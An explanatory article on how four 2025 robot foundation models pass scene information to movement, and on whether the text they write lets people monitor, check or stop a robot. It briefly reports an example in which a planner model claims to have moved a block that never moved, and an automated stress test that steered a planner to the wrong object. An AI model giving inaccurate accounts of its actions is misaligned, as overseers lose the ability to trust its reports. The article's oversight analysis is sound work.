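# What π0.5, Gemini Robotics 1.5, Helix and GR00T N1 show between perception and action

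## How a robot model gets from camera images to movement

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that takes in camera images and a request in ordinary language and outputs movement commands for a robot's arms, hands or whole body. Its developers build it on a network that has already learned about objects and language from the web. It then learns many tasks at once, mostly from recordings of people operating robots by remote control.

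Four such systems from 2025 differ in what the part that interprets the scene passes to the part that produces the movement. In *Helix*, which the humanoid-robot company Figure announced in February, a large network sends one list of numbers to a small, fast one. In *GR00T N1* (2025), an openly available model for humanoid robots that the chip maker NVIDIA released in March, the internal features of a language model steer a separate movement generator. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), which the company Physical Intelligence published in April, describes a model that writes a short command such as "pick up the plate" and then moves. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), from September, pairs a planner that gives instructions in words with a robot model that can write out its reasoning before it acts. Newer versions include π0.7 and GR00T N1.7.

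A person standing near the robot who asked for a plate and reads "pick up the knife" can press the stop button. They couldn't spot the mistake from a list of numbers unless somebody had built a tool to decode it.

### From images to text, and from text to movement

All four systems build on a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images and text and writes text. PaliGemma, the Google model inside π0.5, is a small and well-documented one. *PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) describes three parts. An image encoder turns each picture into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each patch of the picture. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 256 vectors. A single layer then converts these vectors to the length the language model uses for its inputs. The language model, which has about two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), receives the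 image vectors and the request as one sequence. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and writes its answer one token at a time, each depending on everything before it. On its own, such a model can name the objects on a kitchen counter but cannot move a robot to lift them.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes the same inputs as a vision-language model (VLM), images and an instruction, but outputs robot movements. The shared inputs are why developers build VLAs from VLMs. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, explains that developers can continue training a finished VLM on robot demonstrations, and that the resulting VLA inherits what the VLM learned from billions of captioned web images. This robot training is mostly imitation. Developers adjust the network until, given the images and the instruction, it assigns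 high probability to the movement the human demonstrator made.

Google's RT-2, an early VLA, wrote movements as text. It divided each dimension of movement into 256 steps and output the step numbers, so each movement was a string of integers. The integers encoded the movement itself, and a person reading them could not tell what the robot was about to do. Most current VLAs add a separate module that outputs continuous numbers. In π0.5, this module is a smaller set of weights called the action expert, with about 300 million parameters.

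### Action chunks

Nearly all these models output target positions, either joint angles or a pose for the hand, according to Zhang and Deng's (2026) survey in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*. Fixed control loops underneath the network, running up to a thousand times a second, calculate how hard each motor must push to reach those targets. The robots in the π0.5 experiments had two arms with grippers, a wheeled base and a torso that moves up and down, so one set of targets was a list of 18 or 19 numbers. The model issued 50 lists a second. Black and colleagues report that simple controllers followed them without further trajectory planning or collision detection.

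A large network is too slow to compute each of those lists separately. One pass through a VLA takes 50 to 300 milliseconds by Zhang and Deng's figures, while the joint controllers need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. Most VLAs therefore predict an action chunk, a short sequence of movement targets produced at once. A π0.5 chunk holds 50 sets of targets, about 900 numbers in all, and covers one second of movement. A GR00T N1 chunk holds 16 sets. The robot can carry out one chunk while the network computes the next.

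While the robot carries out actions from a chunk, new camera images do not affect its targets. If a cup tips over during this time, the control loops keep pushing towards positions that the network chose before the cup moved. A safeguard that reads text only between chunks also cannot react to changes during this time.

π0.5 and GR00T N1 fill their chunks by flow matching, a method that *Causality–Δ* (2026) credits to Lipman and colleagues and describes as learning a velocity field that carries random noise to real data. In training, developers take a real chunk A from a demonstration and a chunk of pure noise ε of the same size, and mix them as τA + (1 − τ)ε, where τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all movement). The straight line from the noise to the movement has the direction A − ε. The network learns to predict that direction from the mixture, the value of τ, the images and the instruction.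 On the robot there is no A to look up, so the network starts from fresh noise, predicts a direction, takes a short step along it, and repeats. Suppose that one number in the chunk starts at −0.4 and the right value is 0.8. The direction is then 1.2, and four steps of a quarter each give −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. GR00T N1 takes four steps and π0.5 takes ten, moving every number in the chunk together. Developers accept the extra steps because there may be several good ways to reach a plate. A network that makes a single guess can land on a useless average of them, whereas here different noise can lead to different complete movements. The half-finished chunks along the way contain nothing readable.

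### Words or a vector

The VLM part of the model has to pass information about the scene to the part that produces movement. It can write a subtask, a short text command for one step of a longer task, which the movement part takes as an instruction. It can also use a latent handoff, in which numerical features pass from one part of the network to another without being turned into words.

*The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning in language models, describes what happens where the two routes divide. A language model first computes a hidden state, one long vector, and then picks a single token from it. Anything else the vector represented, such as a second plausible step or uncertainty about which step is right, is lost when the model picks the token. For a robot at a crowded sink, the vector might represent both the plate and the bowl on top of it, while the text will mention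 only the plate. A latent handoff skips the token selection, so the extra content survives, but there is no text for people to read.

In π0.5, the action expert receives the written subtask and also draws on the VLM's internal numerical features for the camera images. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which compares π0.5 with GR00T N1.7, points out that these features are the action expert's only access to the observation. A subtask can therefore be accurate and still leave out something that shapes the movement, such as which edge of the plate the gripper will close on. Planning and movement are more cleanly separated when two models exchange only text. In Google DeepMind's system, an orchestrator, a separate model that plans the task, sends plain-language instructions to the model that moves the robot, although that second model also receives its own view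 of the scene.

A vector of numbers can hold far more information than a short text subtask. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, count the distinct messages that each format allows. With a vocabulary of V entries, n tokens can form at most Vⁿ sequences, or n × log₂V bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no distinction. A configuration file for a version of PaliGemma on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, lists a vocabulary of 257,216 entries, or about 18 bits a token. A subtask of five tokens can therefore carry at most about 90 bits. A hypothetical vector of 1,000 sixteen-bit numbers can hold up to 16,000 bits, nearly 180 times as much. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, get a wider gap by comparing a single token, at about 15 bits, with a hidden state of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers, at 40,960 bits.

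These figures are calculated upper limits, and none of the four robots uses the 1,000-number vector. In practice, both the tokens and the vector carry less. Almost all five-token sequences are gibberish, and a robot that only chooses among 1,000 different subtasks sends about 10 bits each time, however long the wording. For vectors, Liu and colleagues' formula counts only the useful numbers and the levels that the receiving network can distinguish. If 50 of the 1,000 numbers mattered, with four distinguishable levels each, the vector would carry 100 bits, about the same as the upper limit for the five tokens. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) similarly caps the reliable bits in each dimension. The amount that a particular robot's vector carries has to be measured by experiment.

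A five-token command carries 90 bits, or about a tenth of a bit for each of the roughly 900 numbers in one second of π0.5's movement. The comparison is somewhat unfair because smooth movements are repetitive and compress well, but the command plainly leaves most of the movement unspecified. The rest has to come from the images and from training.

### Four questions to ask of each system

How far a person could rely on reading a robot's output depends on four things:

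1. Does the system write any words?
2. Does it write them before the movement?
3. Does the movement depend on them?
4. Who can see them and stop the robot?

A readable intermediate consists of words that the system produces after it perceives the scene and before its motors move. The user's request does not qualify, because it existed before the robot perceived the scene, and neither do integers like RT-2's. A subtask would qualify, and so would a thinking trace, which is text that a model writes for itself before it gives an answer or an action.

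Text can appear too late to help the person beside the arm, as when a log entry is written after the plate is already in the sink, though an investigator could still use it. Text that appears before a movement can also be out of date by the time the arm moves. π0.5 chooses subtasks less often than it produces movements, so one line of text may have to cover several chunks of movement, and the scene can change in the meantime.

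Dependence is the hardest of the four to establish. A model could write "pick up the plate" and reach for the bowl if the image features were driving the movement and the text had little effect. Even if the text and movement agreed over many trials, both could follow separately from the same images. A proper test has to change the text while keeping the images the same, then check whether the arm moves differently.

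The fourth question depends as much on people and equipment as on networks. Text that stays on the robot's onboard computer can't warn a bystander. A person or program has to receive it, have time to judge it, and be able to stop the motors. When a chunk lasts a second, a person will often still be reading when the arm starts to move, unless the system waits for approval. A monitoring program could be faster if someone has specified what it should look for.

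### System 1 and System 2

Figure and NVIDIA both call the slow part of their systems, which interprets the scene and the request, System 2, and the fast part, which produces movement, System 1. These names can mislead readers about whether a system writes any words. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West coined them around 2000, using System 1 for quick, automatic judgement and System 2 for slow, effortful reasoning. Daniel Kahneman, also a psychologist, popularized them in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. *GR00T N1* cites Kahneman as the inspiration for its design. Figure echoes the book's title, saying that System 2 can "think slow" about goals and System 1 can "think fast" to carry out and adjust actions.

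In these robots, the analogy mainly describes a difference in speed. Helix's System 2 runs seven to nine times a second and its System 1 runs 200 times; in GR00T N1 the rates are 10 and 120. In both, System 2 is a VLM, a kind of network that can write text, but it passes numbers to System 1: a single vector in Helix, and a set of features from a middle layer of the language model in GR00T N1. The name "System 2" does not imply that it produces sentences, even though people often experience slow reasoning as talking to themselves.

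## π0.5: one model writes the next step and then makes the movement

Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in three homes that were not in its training data. In the second home, a person gave the robot a single instruction, "place the dishes in the sink". Black and colleagues show frames from that run captioned with the subtasks the model wrote, including "pick up plate", "put plate in the sink", "pick up the spoon", "put cup in the sink" and "pick up bowl".

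### One cycle, from request to motors

A cycle starts with planning. The network takes in the request, images from four cameras (one facing forward, one facing backward and one on each wrist) and the robot's state (joint angles, gripper positions, torso height and base speed). The software rounds each state reading to one of a fixed set of levels and puts the result in the prompt as text. The VLM then uses these inputs to write a subtask.

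The action expert then produces a chunk of 50 sets of targets, covering one second of movement, in ten flow-matching steps. It uses the subtask, the robot's state and images from three of the four cameras, excluding the backward-facing one.

Simple proportional-derivative (PD) controllers follow these targets. They push harder the further a joint is from its target, and less when the joint is already moving fast. They do not check for collisions, so if the subtask is right but the arm's path runs through a wine glass, the subtask text doesn't show the problem and no later software stops the arm.

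Black and colleagues do not report how often the model writes a new subtask, but their scoring sheet allows a rough estimate. The dishes task starts with four dishes near the sink, and the robot earns one point for picking up each dish and another for putting it in the sink, so a perfect run has eight steps. Many multi-stage tasks took two to five minutes. If the dishes task took that long and its steps were equal, each step would last 15 to 38 seconds, and one line of text would cover roughly 750 to 1,900 sets of targets. At that pace, a person who reads "pick up the knife" a second or two after it appears would often have time to press the stop button before the gripper closes.

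The wording varies a little. In the third home, where the robot was collecting laundry, one run contains both "put the shirt in the laundry basket" and "put clothes in the laundry basket". A monitoring program that compared each line with a list of approved phrases would need to treat these two as equivalent.

### The factorisation

Black and colleagues write the two stages as a product of two probabilities:

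π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) × π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ)

Here, o is the observation (images and state), ℓ is the request, ℓ̂ is the text the model writes, and a is the action chunk. The rightmost factor is the planning stage, which gives the probability of each subtask given the observation and the request. The other factor is the movement stage, which gives the probability of each action chunk given the observation and the subtask.

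The chain rule of probability alone would give π(a | o, ℓ̂, ℓ) for the movement stage, which still includes the request ℓ. π0.5 leaves ℓ out by design, so once the subtask exists, the request has no further influence on that chunk. If "clean the kitchen" and "place the dishes in the sink" both lead to "pick up plate" at the same counter, the movements follow the same distribution.

It also means that the movement stage loses anything in the request that the subtask omits. If a person adds that the blue plate is cracked and needs gentle handling, the arm can respond only if the model writes something like "gently pick up the blue plate". Black and colleagues acknowledge that π0.5 handles only fairly simple prompts. The arrangement is still useful for someone reading along, because the line on the screen is the whole instruction that the action expert receives.

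The equation can hold even if the text makes no difference to the movement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model writes "pick up plate" 70% of the time and "pick up cup" 30% of the time. If the arm goes for the plate in 95% of cases after "pick up plate" and 5% after "pick up cup", it goes for the plate 68% of the time overall (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05), and the text predicts the movement well. The equation would also hold if the arm went for the plate 68% of the time after either text, but then reading the text would not help predict the movement.

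### What goes round the text

π0.5 is a transformer, a network in which each position in the input sequence can draw on features computed at other positions. Engineers call this operation attention, and they use a mask to set which positions can draw on which. In π0.5, the images, the prompt and the robot's state form a block called the prefix, and every part of the prefix can attend to every other part. The action expert has 50 positions of its own, one for each set of targets. These attend to the whole prefix and to one another. The VLM and the action expert both have 18 layers, and the expert draws on the VLM's features layer by layer instead of waiting for a finished output.

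Information flows only from the VLM to the action expert. No part of the VLM attends to the action expert, so a half-finished movement cannot influence the text. The text therefore can't be a description that the model wrote after producing the movement.

The action expert needs the image and state features as well as the words, because "put plate in the sink" contains no coordinates. The text gives a goal but doesn't specify which hand to use, what path to take, how fast to move, or what the other arm does in the meantime. Lowering the plate and dropping it from a height would both fit the text. If there are two plates on the counter, "pick up plate" doesn't identify which one.

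For some training recordings, annotators marked the relevant objects with bounding boxes (rectangles given as image coordinates), and the model learned to write the boxes before the subtask. One example has boxes for a mitten and a drawer, followed by "move left arm forward and pick up mitten". If the robot's software drew such a box over the live camera picture, a person could see which mitten the text referred to. However, when Black and colleagues describe what the model writes on a working robot, they mention only the subtask.

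### Are the words encoded afresh?

The attention mask poses a problem for the factorisation. During planning, the image positions attend to the request, so the image features contain information about the request by the time the model writes a subtask. If the action expert used those same features, the request would still affect the movement, and so might anything else the network had computed during planning but not written down. A second pass from scratch, with the subtask replacing the request in the prompt, would prevent this.

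Black and colleagues do not state whether the robot makes a second pass through the model, but the evidence fairly strongly suggests that it does. The equation makes sense only if the movement stage starts without the request. The two stages also use different sets of cameras, which is hard to reconcile with one shared set of features, and the paper's overview diagram shows the predicted subtask going back into the model as a "low-level command". In one experiment, the movement stage ran on subtasks from a human and from GPT-4, which could pass it only words. The main evidence against a second pass is a sentence that describes the model learning subtasks and actions together during training from the observation and the high-level command. That could mean that the request stayed in the prompt.

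If there is a second pass to produce the movement, it receives only the text from planning, not the rear camera's view. A laundry basket behind the robot, out of sight of the other three cameras, can then affect the next action chunk only through a line such as "put clothes in the laundry basket".

In that respect π0.5 behaves much like two models that exchange text. Physical Intelligence's earlier Hi Robot system, from February 2025, was such a pair, with one VLM writing the steps and a separate model carrying them out. The company presented it as a way for robots to work through complex tasks while taking feedback from people. π0.5 uses the same VLM weights for both stages and adds the action expert for movement.

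### How the model learned to write subtasks

When a recorded task had several steps, annotators labeled each step with a short description, and the network learned to predict that description from the images and the overall command. Examples of mobile robots doing housework made up only 2.4% of the first training stage. The rest came from other robots, the web and the subtask labels themselves.

Physical Intelligence then added a small set of examples in which experts controlled the robot only through language. The expert chose each subtask in real time, and the trained movement stage carried it out. In two examples from the paper, a person replaced the model's "put plate in sink" with "put plate on rack" and its "push the top drawer" with "pick up blue shirt". These replacements became training data for the planning stage.

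A single objective trains both skills:

loss = (error in predicting text) + α × (error in predicting movement)²

The text error is large when the network gives the correct next token a low probability. The movement error is the gap between the flow-matching direction that the action expert predicts and the true one. For the first 280,000 training steps, α is zero and there is no action expert. During this stage, the network learns movements as tokens produced by a compression scheme called FAST. For the last 80,000 steps, Physical Intelligence sets α to 10 and adds the action expert with random starting weights.

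FAST tokens speed up training, but generating them one at a time would be too slow for a moving robot, so the finished system uses the action expert. During training, the mask hides the FAST tokens from the expert because they encode the same movement it is learning to predict.

### Seven ways to choose the next step

Black and colleagues tested how much the planning stage matters by changing what chose the next step. They used four chores: putting dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and making a bed. Each method had about ten trials per chore, roughly 40 in all. The team alternated between methods so that changes in the room or the robot would affect them all.

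| What chose the next step | Result |
|---|---|
| π0.5, writing subtasks | Best |
| π0.5 with no written subtask; the request went straight to the movement stage | Second |
| A human expert | Below the full model |
| π0.5 trained without web data | Significantly worse than the full model |
| π0.5 trained without the examples of people driving the robot by language | Significantly worse than the full model |
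| No written subtask, and no subtask examples in training either | Significantly worse than the full model |
| GPT-4, with a task description and a list of common subtasks | Last |

The second row matters most for anyone who hopes to read the robot's text. This version was fully trained, including on the subtask labels, but wrote nothing when it ran. It still beat every alternative except the full model, while the version that had never trained on subtasks did much worse. Black and colleagues conclude that writing the subtask helps, but that a significant part of the benefit comes from having trained on subtasks.

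So on these chores a developer can switch the text off with little loss in performance. The network can go from the instruction "place the dishes in the sink" to reaching for a plate without first writing "pick up plate". A company that wanted to save computing time would therefore have a reason to remove the only part of the process that a person can read.

Forty trials per method are too few to establish how small the loss is. If scores on individual trials had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points (an assumed figure), the difference between two methods would have a standard error of about 7 points, and chance could easily produce a gap of 10. The four chores were also short and appeared in the training data, although the rooms were new. The longest had eight scored steps, and a job with thirty might depend more on the written plan.

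The human expert's result seems odd because Black and colleagues had included the expert as an upper bound. They don't explain it directly, but when comparing π0.5 with GPT-4, they suggest that the planning stage learns strategies that help the movement stage succeed, which may also explain the expert's result. A person might choose a sensible next step but word it unlike the training labels or give it at an awkward moment. If so, letting a person write every subtask could make the robot less competent. This isn't evidence against having a person only watch for dangerous subtasks and stop the robot, which the experiment did not test.

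GPT-4's last place is limited evidence of how well general models can do this task. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and was used here without any training on robot data, and much stronger general models have appeared since.

The results for individual chores are less clear-cut than the averages. Black and colleagues describe the planning stage as critical for the drawer and the dishes, where performance fell substantially without subtask training. But they also list the dishes, along with the laundry, as a task where the choice of planner matters less. These statements are in some tension, though both could be true because the first concerns training and the second concerns the choice of planner.

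The paper also reports that the planning stage is easily diverted from the task. It sometimes had the robot open and close the same drawer several times while putting items away. The text output would then repeat the same pair of lines, which a reader or a simple program could detect.

### The public weights do not write subtasks

The publicly released version of π0.5 generates movements without first writing the next step. *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)*, the model card for the copy in Hugging Face's robotics library, says the model supports only the flow-matching action head because Physical Intelligence did not release subtask prediction. This was still the case in August 2026. Hugging Face said its team was working on support for the missing parts.

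Physical Intelligence's public code has the same gap. In *Add optional pi0.5 subtask prediction stage*, taivu1998 proposes adding the missing stage and points out that the code turns the prompt into tokens and predicts actions directly. The proposal was still waiting for a decision in June 2026. The camera inputs are also consistent with this gap. SGLang, a program for running models on servers, lists three images for the public base model, one main view and one from each wrist. These are the views the movement stage uses in the paper, without the rear view that planning uses.

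These users effectively have the version in the second row of the table, which turns a request into movement targets without writing any text in between. The model card listed about 21,000 downloads in a month and 328 fine-tuned versions, which other people had made by training the weights further. Those versions don't write any text either, unless their makers added a subtask stage.

Some people have added one. For *pi0.5 subtask fine-tune*, volunteers trained the public weights for 100 steps on 30 episodes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, using a single graphics processor. The model's combined error on text and movement fell from 3.04 to 0.23. The network evidently needs little training to learn the format, but this result is no evidence that it would write sensible subtasks in an unfamiliar kitchen. In *pi05_subtask base checkpoint*, dgrachev offers a version for a LeRobot plug-in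 that generates subtasks. Its weights are identical to the public ones, and only two settings files differ.

### From π0.6 to π0.7

Physical Intelligence kept the subtask in π0.6, described in a November 2025 model card. OpenTau, an outside open-source reimplementation, quotes the card as saying that π0.6 "preserves the hierarchical design of π0.5". The VLM grew to about four billion parameters and the action expert to about 860 million, while the number of denoising steps fell from ten to five. The original is closed-source, according to *OpenPIE-0.6*, another outside reimplementation. In OpenTau's version, text prediction is off by default, so the model goes straight from request to movement unless that setting is changed.

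π∗0.6 appeared the same month and learned from practice as well as from demonstrations. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained a second network to estimate how close the robot was to finishing a task. They used its estimates to label each recorded action as better or worse than expected. The robot model receives that label as an extra input during training, so that developers can later ask it for the better kind of action. On some of the hardest tasks the method more than doubled the number of successes per hour, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

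The label affects how the robot moves but doesn't appear in any subtask, so the same line of text could accompany quite different movements depending on how the developers set the label. The second network's estimate, a number between −1 and 0, rises as the task progresses and, in the examples that Amin and colleagues show, drops when the robot makes a mistake. They built it for training, but a program could in principle monitor it on a working robot as a warning signal.

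π0.7, from April 2026, alters the role of the text much more. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, put both the original task and the subtask into the prompt for the movement stage. Their sample prompt has "peel vegetables" as the task and "pick up the peeler" as the subtask. It then gives a target duration, a quality score of 5 out of 5, a flag that rules out mistakes, and the type of control. The movement stage has the form

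π(a | o, ℓ, ℓ̂, g, m, c)

where o now includes up to six earlier frames from each camera, g stands for pictures of the intended result, m for the speed, quality and mistake settings, and c for the type of control. The request ℓ is back, so π0.5's factorisation no longer applies. A warning about a cracked plate can now affect the movement without showing up in the subtask. That may well be good for the plate. For a person reading the subtasks, it means that the line on the screen is only part of the instruction.

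In π0.7, the subtask can come from a planning model or a person, or the developers can leave it out. The planning model has the same architecture as the movement model but runs separately, which brings the design closer to Hi Robot again. Ai and colleagues randomly removed parts of the prompt during training so that the model would work with whatever remained. Running without text, which was an experimental condition for π0.5, is a normal way to use π0.7.

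The pictures of the intended result are new. Ai and colleagues point out that "open the fridge door" does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle, so they added a separate image generator with 14 billion parameters. It takes the current camera images and the subtask and produces pictures of what the cameras should show a few seconds later. The wrist views can show the position of the gripper, a detail that π0.5's text leaves open. The pictures are not a readable intermediate in the strict sense, because they are not words, but somebody watching them on a screen might learn more than from the subtask. They are optional and take a lot of computing power. One set takes 1.25 seconds to generate on four high-end graphics processors, and the system makes a new set every four seconds or whenever the subtask changes.

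Subtasks and pictures come from processes that run alongside the movement model, which uses the latest ones available. The arm therefore keeps moving under the old subtask while the planning model writes the next one. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of the 50 sets of targets in a chunk before switching to a new chunk, so a robot that runs at 50 sets a second responds to new camera images every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. A person who wanted to approve each subtask before the arm acted on it would need to change the software.

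The text matters much more for unfamiliar jobs than it did for π0.5's household chores. Ai and colleagues had no robot recordings of their own of anyone cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, and they report that asking for the whole job at once would not work. The robot could do it when a person gave it one step at a time, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The team then trained the planning model on those spoken steps, and the robot performed about as well by itself as it had with the person's help. Without the text, the robot would do much worse on this job, at least until the model had been trained on the job itself.

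As of late October 2026, π0.7 was the newest numbered model on Physical Intelligence's list of releases. On October 13, the company opened a test version of a service that lets customers fine-tune its latest models and run them from the cloud on their own robots. The launch notice does not mention whether the service returns the subtask text along with the movement targets.

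## Gemini Robotics-ER: a separate planner that instructs the robot in words

π0.5 does its planning and its movement with largely the same weights. The system that Google DeepMind announced in September 2025 gives the two jobs to separate models. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is the orchestrator, a VLM that talks to the user, plans the task and judges whether each step has succeeded. ER stands for "embodied reasoning", the company's term for reasoning about physical scenes and tasks. Gemini Robotics 1.5 is the VLA that moves the robot, and the planner sends it instructions in ordinary language.

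The planner does much of its work by calling tools, which are functions in other programs. The planner writes out a function's name and inputs, and the other program runs the function and sends back the result. Web search is one such tool. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, the VLA is another, and its input is an instruction in words, so the planner uses the same kind of call to request that a jacket be moved as it does to request a weather forecast.

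*Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) gives the example of a person asking a robot to sort objects into compost, recycling and trash bins. The right bin depends on local rules, so the planner has to look up the rules, identify the objects and match each object to a bin before any arm moves. A VLA that learned from demonstrations in one city would have no way to find out that pizza boxes go in the compost in another.

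### Packing for London

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* follows the request "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London" through the system. With the user's permission, the planner opens a travel itinerary and a recent weather forecast and works out which clothes would be suitable. It then writes a plan as a series of instructions, such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage", and sends them to the VLA.

The planner passes that sentence to the VLA, which breaks it into shorter pieces, each covering a few seconds of movement. The VLA can write these out too, but the planner has no further role in the step until it has to judge the result.

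The planner doesn't pass on the itinerary or the forecast, so someone who reads the instruction learns which garment the robot is about to pack but not why. If the planner had looked up London, Ontario, by mistake, it might still tell the robot to pack the rain jacket. Even if it told the robot to pack a parka instead, a reader would have to know about the trip to notice anything odd.

The instruction also covers more steps than many of π0.5's subtasks. "Pick up plate" is a single grasp, while packing a jacket requires the robot to take it out of the wardrobe, carry it to the suitcase and put it inside. A person who approves the instruction approves all of these steps without seeing how the robot will do them.

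After sending an instruction, the planner determines whether the step is over by using the camera images to answer yes or no to whether the robot has carried it out. One camera is not always enough. In one example, the robot had to move an orange pack of biscuits from a basket to a shelf, next to a blue bowl, and no single view showed whether it had succeeded.

Speed matters as well. Google DeepMind tested this skill on recorded robot runs, asking for a judgement five times a second and accounting for the delay before each answer. Models often took so long that their answers were already out of date. A late answer leaves the robot working on a step it has already finished, or moving on from one that has since gone wrong.

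### A message that other software can hold back

In π0.5, hidden features may pass from the planning stage to the movement stage along with the subtask. Google DeepMind's two models have separate weights. As the company describes the design, the VLA takes in words and camera images and has no input for the planner's hidden features, so information that the planner computes but does not write out does not reach the VLA.

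Google DeepMind's experiments support this description. Its researchers replaced ER 1.5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and the same VLA worked from the new planner's instructions. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the company also trying ER 2, the planner's 2026 successor, with a person operating the robot by remote control in place of the VLA. If a human operator can work from the planner's messages, a human supervisor can presumably read them.

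For developers outside the company, the message also has to pass through their own code. They reach the planner through an API, a service to which their programs send requests over the internet. Google's *Task orchestration*, a worked example for ER 2, shows the whole loop with a pretend robot arm that has to put a blue block in an orange bowl:

1. The developer's program sends the model a picture, the request and a description of two functions. One moves the arm, and the other opens or closes the gripper.
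2. The model replies with one or more function calls, such as a call to close the gripper.
3. The program reads each call, runs the matching function and returns the result to the model.
4. The loop repeats until the model makes no more calls or the program has gone round 15 times.

The model cannot move anything by itself. After step 2, the call is ordinary data in the developer's program. A few lines of code could save it to a log, compare it with a list of forbidden objects, show it to a person or pass it to a second model for checking. If the check fails, the program does not run the function and the arm does not move. A developer could add a similar check between π0.5's two stages, but only by changing the code that runs the model.

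Pausing for a person to approve an instruction need not disrupt the planner. Google's *Robotics with streaming* requires developers to mark physical actions as "blocking" in the streaming version of ER 2, which takes in live video and sound. The model then waits for the robot to finish one action before it chooses the next, so it would treat a pause for approval the same way as a slow robot.

The planner's calls in the block example are functions with numbers, such as one that moves the arm to coordinates 160 and 440 and keeps it high above the table. A person can read the function's name but would have to plot the coordinates on the picture to see whether the arm was heading for the block or for somebody's hand. A program can immediately check whether the coordinates lie inside a permitted area. An instruction like "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" is harder to check this way because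 it contains no coordinates. The developer chooses the kind of message by connecting the planner either to a VLA that takes instructions in words, which produces a readable log, or to a function that takes coordinates, which produces a list of numbers.

The example also shows that a report written after the movement can be unreliable. The program sends the model only one picture, at the start, and returns the word "success" after every call, whatever happened. In the sample output, the model ends by reporting that it has picked up the blue block and placed it in the orange bowl. No block had moved, because the "arm" was only code that printed messages on a screen. A real installation would return real results and new images, but anyone relying on the model's final report would need to know whether it did.

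A check on the message only works before the function starts. Once the VLA has its instruction, it may run for many seconds, and its movements depend partly on its own camera images. To interrupt it, the developer needs a separate stop function, which ER 2 can also call when a person comes too close.

### Where the failures come from

Google DeepMind tested the pair of models on eight long tasks with two kinds of two-armed robot. Three, called "Sort Trash", "Nut Allergy" and "Mushroom Risotto", needed a web search. Two others required the robot to remember how a scene had looked and restore it. A task with blocks and a drawer had nine distinct steps.

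When the VLA worked alone with its own written reasoning switched on, its average progress on a task was at most 44%. With ER 1.5 as planner, the scores were often close to 80%. Black and colleagues saw a much smaller loss when they switched off π0.5's subtasks, but the tests differ. In Google DeepMind's test, the VLA lost a model that planned better and could search the web, but it could still write its own text. The result gives a company that builds robots for such jobs a practical reason to keep the planner, and therefore its written instructions.

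The researchers also sorted the failed steps by cause, both for ER 1.5 and for Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner:

| Cause of failure | ER 1.5 as planner | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Planning: a wrong plan, or a wrong instruction to the VLA | 9% | 25.5% |
| Success detection: the system ended the step too early or too late | 4% | 6% |
| Action: the VLA did not complete the step | 9% | 13% |
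| All failures | 22% | 44.5% |

With ER 1.5, planning accounts for 9 of the 22 points, or about 41% of the failures. Those could show up as a wrong plan or instruction, so someone reading the messages might catch them before the robot moved. Another 41% were action failures, in which the VLA had a correct instruction but failed to carry it out. The log would show "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" while the jacket lay on the floor. The remaining 18% were timing errors. Each instruction might look fine, but the next one would arrive while the robot was still carrying out the last one, or long after it had finished. A person would have to watch the robot as well as the text to notice.

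Even 41% is an upper limit on what a reader could catch in advance, because recognizing that an instruction is wrong may require seeing the scene. In a separate stress test, an automated attacker prompted the planner to point to green sea salt and vinegar kettle chips. The green packet in the picture held jalapeño chips, and the planner pointed to it anyway. A written instruction to pick up the salt and vinegar chips would have matched the request, so a reader who hadn't seen the picture could not have spotted the error.

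The table counts task failures, such as leaving a sock out of the suitcase, rather than safety failures. If a robot follows a bad instruction exactly and sets a lit candle beside a curtain, it has completed its step, and this counts as a failure only if the person scoring it considers the instruction wrong for the task. The table therefore can't show what share of dangerous movements a reader could prevent.

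Gemini 2.5 Flash failed about twice as often, mostly because it planned worse. Planning errors made up 57% of its failures, so more of its mistakes could have shown up in the text. A better planner makes fewer mistakes that a reader could catch in the instructions, and a larger share of its remaining failures don't show up there.

Action failures also fell, from 13% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 9% with ER 1.5, although the VLA was the same. If each failed step has only one cause, the difference is wider among steps without planning errors. The VLA failed on about 17% of those steps with Flash (74.5% of all steps) and about 10% with ER 1.5 (91% of all steps). ER 1.5 may write instructions that the VLA can follow more easily. The difference could also be chance, since the table doesn't give the number of steps.

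With a failure rate of 22% per step, the robot would complete all nine steps of the drawer task about 11% of the time if failures were independent and it never retried. The planner therefore has to notice when a step has failed and send another instruction. A person following the log may see the same instruction twice in a row, which may mean that the first attempt failed, but this hint appears only after the failure.

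### ER 1.6, ER 2 and Gemini Robotics 2.5

Google DeepMind has kept the separate planner in its newer systems. ER 1.6 added the ability to read pressure gauges and other instruments, an ability the company developed with the robot maker Boston Dynamics, according to TestingCatalog's *Google DeepMind releases Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*. A release table in the newsletter *gemini robotics er 2 explained* dates ER 1.6 to April 14, 2026, but this may be unreliable because the same table puts ER 1.5 in early 2026, months after its actual launch. Google has since shut down ER 1.6 and directs its users to ER 2.

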